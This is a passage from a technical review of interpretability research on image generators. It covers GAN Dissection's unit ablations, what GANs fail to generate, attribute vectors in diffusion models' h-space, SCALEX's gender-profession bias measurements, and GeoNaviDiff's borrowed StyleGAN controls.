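Testing for an internal quantity requires opening up the generator. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this with Progressive GANs trained on LSUN's scenes, such as churches, kitchens and living rooms. They treated each feature map in a layer as a unit and first looked for units that match objects. A segmentation network marked the objects in each generated image, and the researchers measured the overlap as

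$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cup S_c|}.$$

Here $A_u$ is the area where unit $u$ is active above a threshold, and $S_c$ is the area that object $c$ covers. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in the fourth layer matched sofas.

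In a generator with 14 internal layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 onwards units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A latent vector may therefore control an object several layers before any single unit corresponds to it.

A match is still only a reading. The latent code influences every unit, so a unit could be active wherever there are trees without helping to draw them. Bau and colleagues therefore forced units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to their average activity where the object is present. They defined the causal effect of a set of units $U$ on an object $c$ as

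$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})],$$

where $s_c$ records whether the segmentation network finds the object at the chosen location. Objects tended to depend on several units, so the researchers used gradient descent to find sets with a large effect and kept the top 20 units for each object.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from 1,000 generated conference rooms, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if nearly every training image contains it, because training then does little to make the object optional in generated scenes. They did not test this by changing the training data.

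These experiments support the strong claim for some objects. For example, the generator contains a small set of units that match trees and whose activity affects whether trees appear. However, switching units off can create activity patterns that no latent code would produce, so the size of the effect may not reflect what the units do in ordinary images.

#### Doors in buildings but not in the sky

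An experiment with doors shows how much later layers contribute. Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units, at the same values, at one location in various church scenes. This produced doors on buildings, with a size, orientation and style that fitted the wall, but produced nothing in the sky or on trees.

They then traced the change through the generator. It grew from layer to layer, peaking at layer 12, and it affected the last layers more near buildings than near trees and sky. The door units therefore act more like an input whose effect depends on the surroundings than like a fixed image of a door. An attribute vector's effect can depend on the surroundings in the same way. Finding a vector that adds doors to churches wouldn't show which layers determine the door's style, or why doors never appear in the sky.

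#### Checks on the units

The method also found units responsible for visible faults. It took about ten minutes to pick out 20 of the 512 units in one layer by looking at the images that activated them most. On images where these units were highly active, switching them off improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic 72.4% of the time. The comparison with random units is good evidence that the chosen units caused the faults.

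Labels for units inside the generator can also be wrong or missing. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the image patches that most activated each of 512 units. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method labelled 154 of these with high confidence, and most raters accepted the label for 149. In one of the five failures, people saw mostly sofas in the 20 images that activated the unit most, while the automatic method found mostly ceilings across 1,000 images. Another unit responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, for which the segmentation network had no label.

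This approach is harder to apply to age or smiling, because neither covers a clearly marked area of the image. The single-channel edits in StyleSpace are the closest equivalent for faces.

### What a GAN leaves out

An edit can only reach images that the generator can make. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for what generators leave out. They segmented 10,000 generated and 10,000 training images into 336 kinds of object and compared the area each kind covered. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. It left out people more than it left out fountains, although people are more common in the training images, so rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

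The researchers summarised the differences with a version of FID that uses object areas instead of classifier features. These are the scores for bedrooms, where lower is better:

| Images compared with the training set | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, an older GAN | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.6 |

StyleGAN came closest but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

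A low count doesn't show whether the generator is unable to draw an object or just seldom does. To find out, Bau and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs that contained the missing objects. Inverting the whole generator was too unreliable, because a poor reconstruction could come from a failed search. They therefore split the generator into its early layers and its later layers $G_f$, and searched for an input to $G_f$ instead of a latent code. Every image that the full generator $G$ can make passes through the later layers, so

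$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f).$$

If the later layers can't produce an image from any input, no latent code can produce it either.

This search recovered generated images almost perfectly. When it was applied to photographs, large human figures and the parallel lines of fences vanished, and the generator filled in the scene as if they had never been there. Because these objects were omitted entirely rather than blurred or distorted, someone looking only at generated images would have no sign that anything was missing. A bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

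This is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the generator can't produce these objects. The search started from an encoder's estimate and penalised large departures from it. That estimate was probably better for generated images, which the encoder was trained on, than for photographs of unfamiliar scenes.

No attribute vector could have revealed these gaps. Every edited image $G(z + \alpha n)$ is still an image that $G$ can generate, and the classifier labels the codes using only images that $G$ generates. All the edits can therefore succeed even if the model has no representation of a common part of its training data.

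### Editable vectors in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, have no direct equivalent of StyleGAN's W. The starting noise has as many numbers as the image, 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels, and the network processes it again at every step. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2026), by Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues, notes that GAN methods are not straightforward to apply to such iterative models.

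Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid with many channels and then enlarges it again. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed making edits in h-space, their name for the activations in the middle of this network. They reported that the same shift in h-space has a similar effect on different images and across denoising steps. They tested this on images of people, dogs, churches, bedrooms and artistic portraits.

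Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found attribute vectors in h-space much as researchers had in GANs. They generated faces with a model trained on CelebA, scored them with an attribute classifier, and subtracted the average activity of the lowest-scoring faces from that of the highest-scoring ones. The resulting vector has a part with 32,768 numbers for each denoising step. They added this vector to the activity as the model generated a new face.

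In their example, a smile vector in h-space became stable with a few labelled faces, while one in the starting noise took more than 200. These edits are also interventions, but they change activity inside the network rather than its input, so they are closer to switching units on and off than to moving a GAN's code. H-space also doesn't contain the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two faces, features such as gender changed places but the backgrounds stayed, because the U-Net has connections that bypass its middle.

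Haas and colleagues measured side effects with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. This is a useful check because a different classifier had supplied the labels. They edited 100 faces in each of ten runs, first with the original vectors and then after projecting out the other attributes' vectors.

| Vector | Change in target, original | Largest side effect, original | Change in target, projected | Largest side effect, projected |
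|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

The original and projected smile vectors changed smiling by almost the same amount, but the original changed gender by 0.31 and the projected one by only 0.09. Two different vectors in a real model therefore passed the same test for smiling. Three of the five original vectors changed another attribute more than the one they were meant to change, though CLIP's scores may not be comparable across attributes.

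Projection helped a great deal but sometimes created new side effects. For example, the glasses vector's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. This may be because Haas and colleagues projected out differences between class averages, which match the detecting vectors only if the activity varies equally in all directions.

### SCALEX and the distance between prompts

Finding a vector for every attribute with a classifier is slow. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) uses text prompts instead. The method gives a prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion and records the activity in h-space. To get one stable vector for each prompt, it uses an add-on that lets the model predict the finished image in a single step.

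Their main experiment concerns gender and professions. They used ChatGPT to generate ten descriptions for each of ten professions, then made a male and a female version of each. They compared the vectors by

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance and $h_f$, $h_m$ and $h_0$ are the vectors for the female, male and neutral prompts. A positive value means that the neutral prompt lies closer to the male one. They also generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to count how many showed women. CLIP agreed with human labels on 96% of 1,800 images. Six of the professions are in the table, for version 1.5 of the model and for the larger SDXL.

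| Profession | Δ, version 1.5 | Images of women | Δ, SDXL | Images of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% | 0.0172 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

In the published figures, Δ correlates with the share of women across all ten professions at about −0.86 for version 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. The distances therefore reflect the images fairly well overall, but not for every profession. For instance, chefs have a lower Δ than doctors in both models but far fewer images of women.

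The result depends somewhat on wording. In version 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave scores that correlated at 0.92 with the originals, while using "Ms." and "Mr." gave a correlation of 0.72. In SDXL, the correlation for "Ms." and "Mr." was 0.50. Some of the prompts meant to be neutral contain "his" or "her", including one for a teacher and one for a lawyer, which may have shifted those scores slightly.

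SCALEX mostly involves reading h-space rather than editing it. The prompt influences both h-space and the image, so the two can agree even if gender reaches the image by another route. Zeng and colleagues tested whether h-space affects gender in the image by subtracting the vector for a portrait of a man and adding the one for a portrait of a woman. This turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. A vector found with the one-step add-on also worked in the ordinary model. However, they showed only a handful of example images and did not report success rates or side effects, so the evidence that h-space carries gender information is much stronger than the evidence that its vectors control gender selectively.

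### GeoNaviDiff and borrowed controls

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, combine the two kinds of model. StyleSpace channels offer specific controls, but StyleGAN reproduces photographs imperfectly. Diffusion models reproduce them well but have no ready-made list of controls. GeoNaviDiff therefore trains a network, the Navigator, to translate a change in a StyleSpace channel into a change in h-space:

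1. Find StyleGAN's closest reconstruction of a photograph.
2. Change one StyleSpace channel to make an edited copy of the reconstruction.
3. Add the same noise to the photograph, the reconstruction and the edited copy, and record the h-space activity for each.
4. Measure the direction from the reconstruction to the edited copy, and carry it over to the photograph's position in h-space.
5. Train the Navigator to predict this direction from the channel change, the denoising step and the photograph's activity.

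Comparing the edited copy with the reconstruction instead of the photograph keeps StyleGAN's reconstruction errors out of the direction. After training, the Navigator doesn't need an edited copy, and the same network works for every channel.

The edit follows an arc, for a reason similar to White's argument for spherical interpolation in Z. Adding a perpendicular shift half as long as $h$ would make $h$ about 12% longer. The length of $h$ is correlated with the activity that bypasses the middle of the U-Net, and upsetting this relation causes visible artefacts. GeoNaviDiff instead rotates $h$ by an angle $\theta$ towards a perpendicular direction $e$ of length 1,

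$$h' = \|h\|\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} + \sin\theta\; e\right),$$

which leaves its length unchanged.

Sun and colleagues compared GeoNaviDiff with ten other methods. OFlow measures how much an edit changes other parts of the image, so lower is better. DCI here is the disentanglement score, and higher is better.

| Images | Method | FID | PPL | OFlow | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | GeoNaviDiff | 26.8 | 42.4 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
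| Faces (FFHQ) | Best other result | 52.6 | 94.3 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Animal faces | GeoNaviDiff | 13.7 | 68.6 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Animal faces | Best other result | 20.9 | 89.0 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Cars | GeoNaviDiff | 18.9 | 71.4 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Cars | Best other result | 24.6 | 93.6 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

GeoNaviDiff beat all ten other methods on every score reported. Each "best other" figure is the best result among those ten on that score, so the figures come from different methods. Perceptual path length (PPL) here measures smoothness along edits, so it isn't comparable with StyleGAN's PPL scores, which are for paths between random latent codes.

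These are good editing results, but they provide less evidence about how the diffusion model itself arranges features, because StyleGAN supplied the controls and the Navigator learned a direction that depends on the photograph and the denoising step. The DCI score of 0.76 for faces is close to the 0.75 that Wu and colleagues measured for StyleSpace alone. The two tests may have used different attributes, but the similarity suggests that much of the selectivity could come from StyleGAN's channels. GeoNaviDiff does show that a diffusion model can carry out such edits when another model specifies them.

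### Do diffusion models have semantic axes?

In *LatentGandr*, Li and colleagues are more sceptical, writing that diffusion models "lack clearly defined semantic axes" because they build an image gradually from noise, whereas a GAN generates it directly from a structured code. They make this claim while reviewing earlier work and don't test it.

The claim fits the starting noise better than it fits h-space. One sign is that the smile vector needed so many more examples in the noise. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) found useful directions in the noisy images, but calculated a local set of directions instead of one set for the whole space. In h-space, one vector for smiling or age works on many faces, which is all that InterFaceGAN established for Z and W. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) also reports that the styles of different artists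 form separate clusters in h-space at each of four noise levels, though this alone doesn't show that moving between clusters changes the style.

Li and colleagues have a stronger case if "axes" means single coordinates with clear meanings. Sun and colleagues agree that h-space has no explicit, reusable controls, which is why they borrowed StyleGAN's. But W doesn't have them either, and researchers had to search for the useful channels in StyleSpace. The contrast between GANs and diffusion models is therefore partly a contrast between StyleSpace and other latent spaces, including W.

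A new latent space built for an iterative model doesn't automatically have meaningful axes. Turan and colleagues trained an encoder that turns the curved path from noise to image into linear motion, and found coherent editing directions in the new space. They also proved that requiring linear motion determines the coordinates only up to an invertible linear transformation. A decoder that turns the coordinates back into images can determine which of these equivalent coordinate systems is used, but a decoder trained alongside the encoder could learn to undo the transformation, just as StyleGAN's synthesis network can.

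The evidence for h-space is also strongest for aligned faces. Haas and colleagues found the main directions less interpretable in models trained on images of churches and bedrooms. H-space requires a U-Net because it lies in that network's narrow middle layer. Diffusion models built on transformers have no such layer, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether they contain anything comparable.
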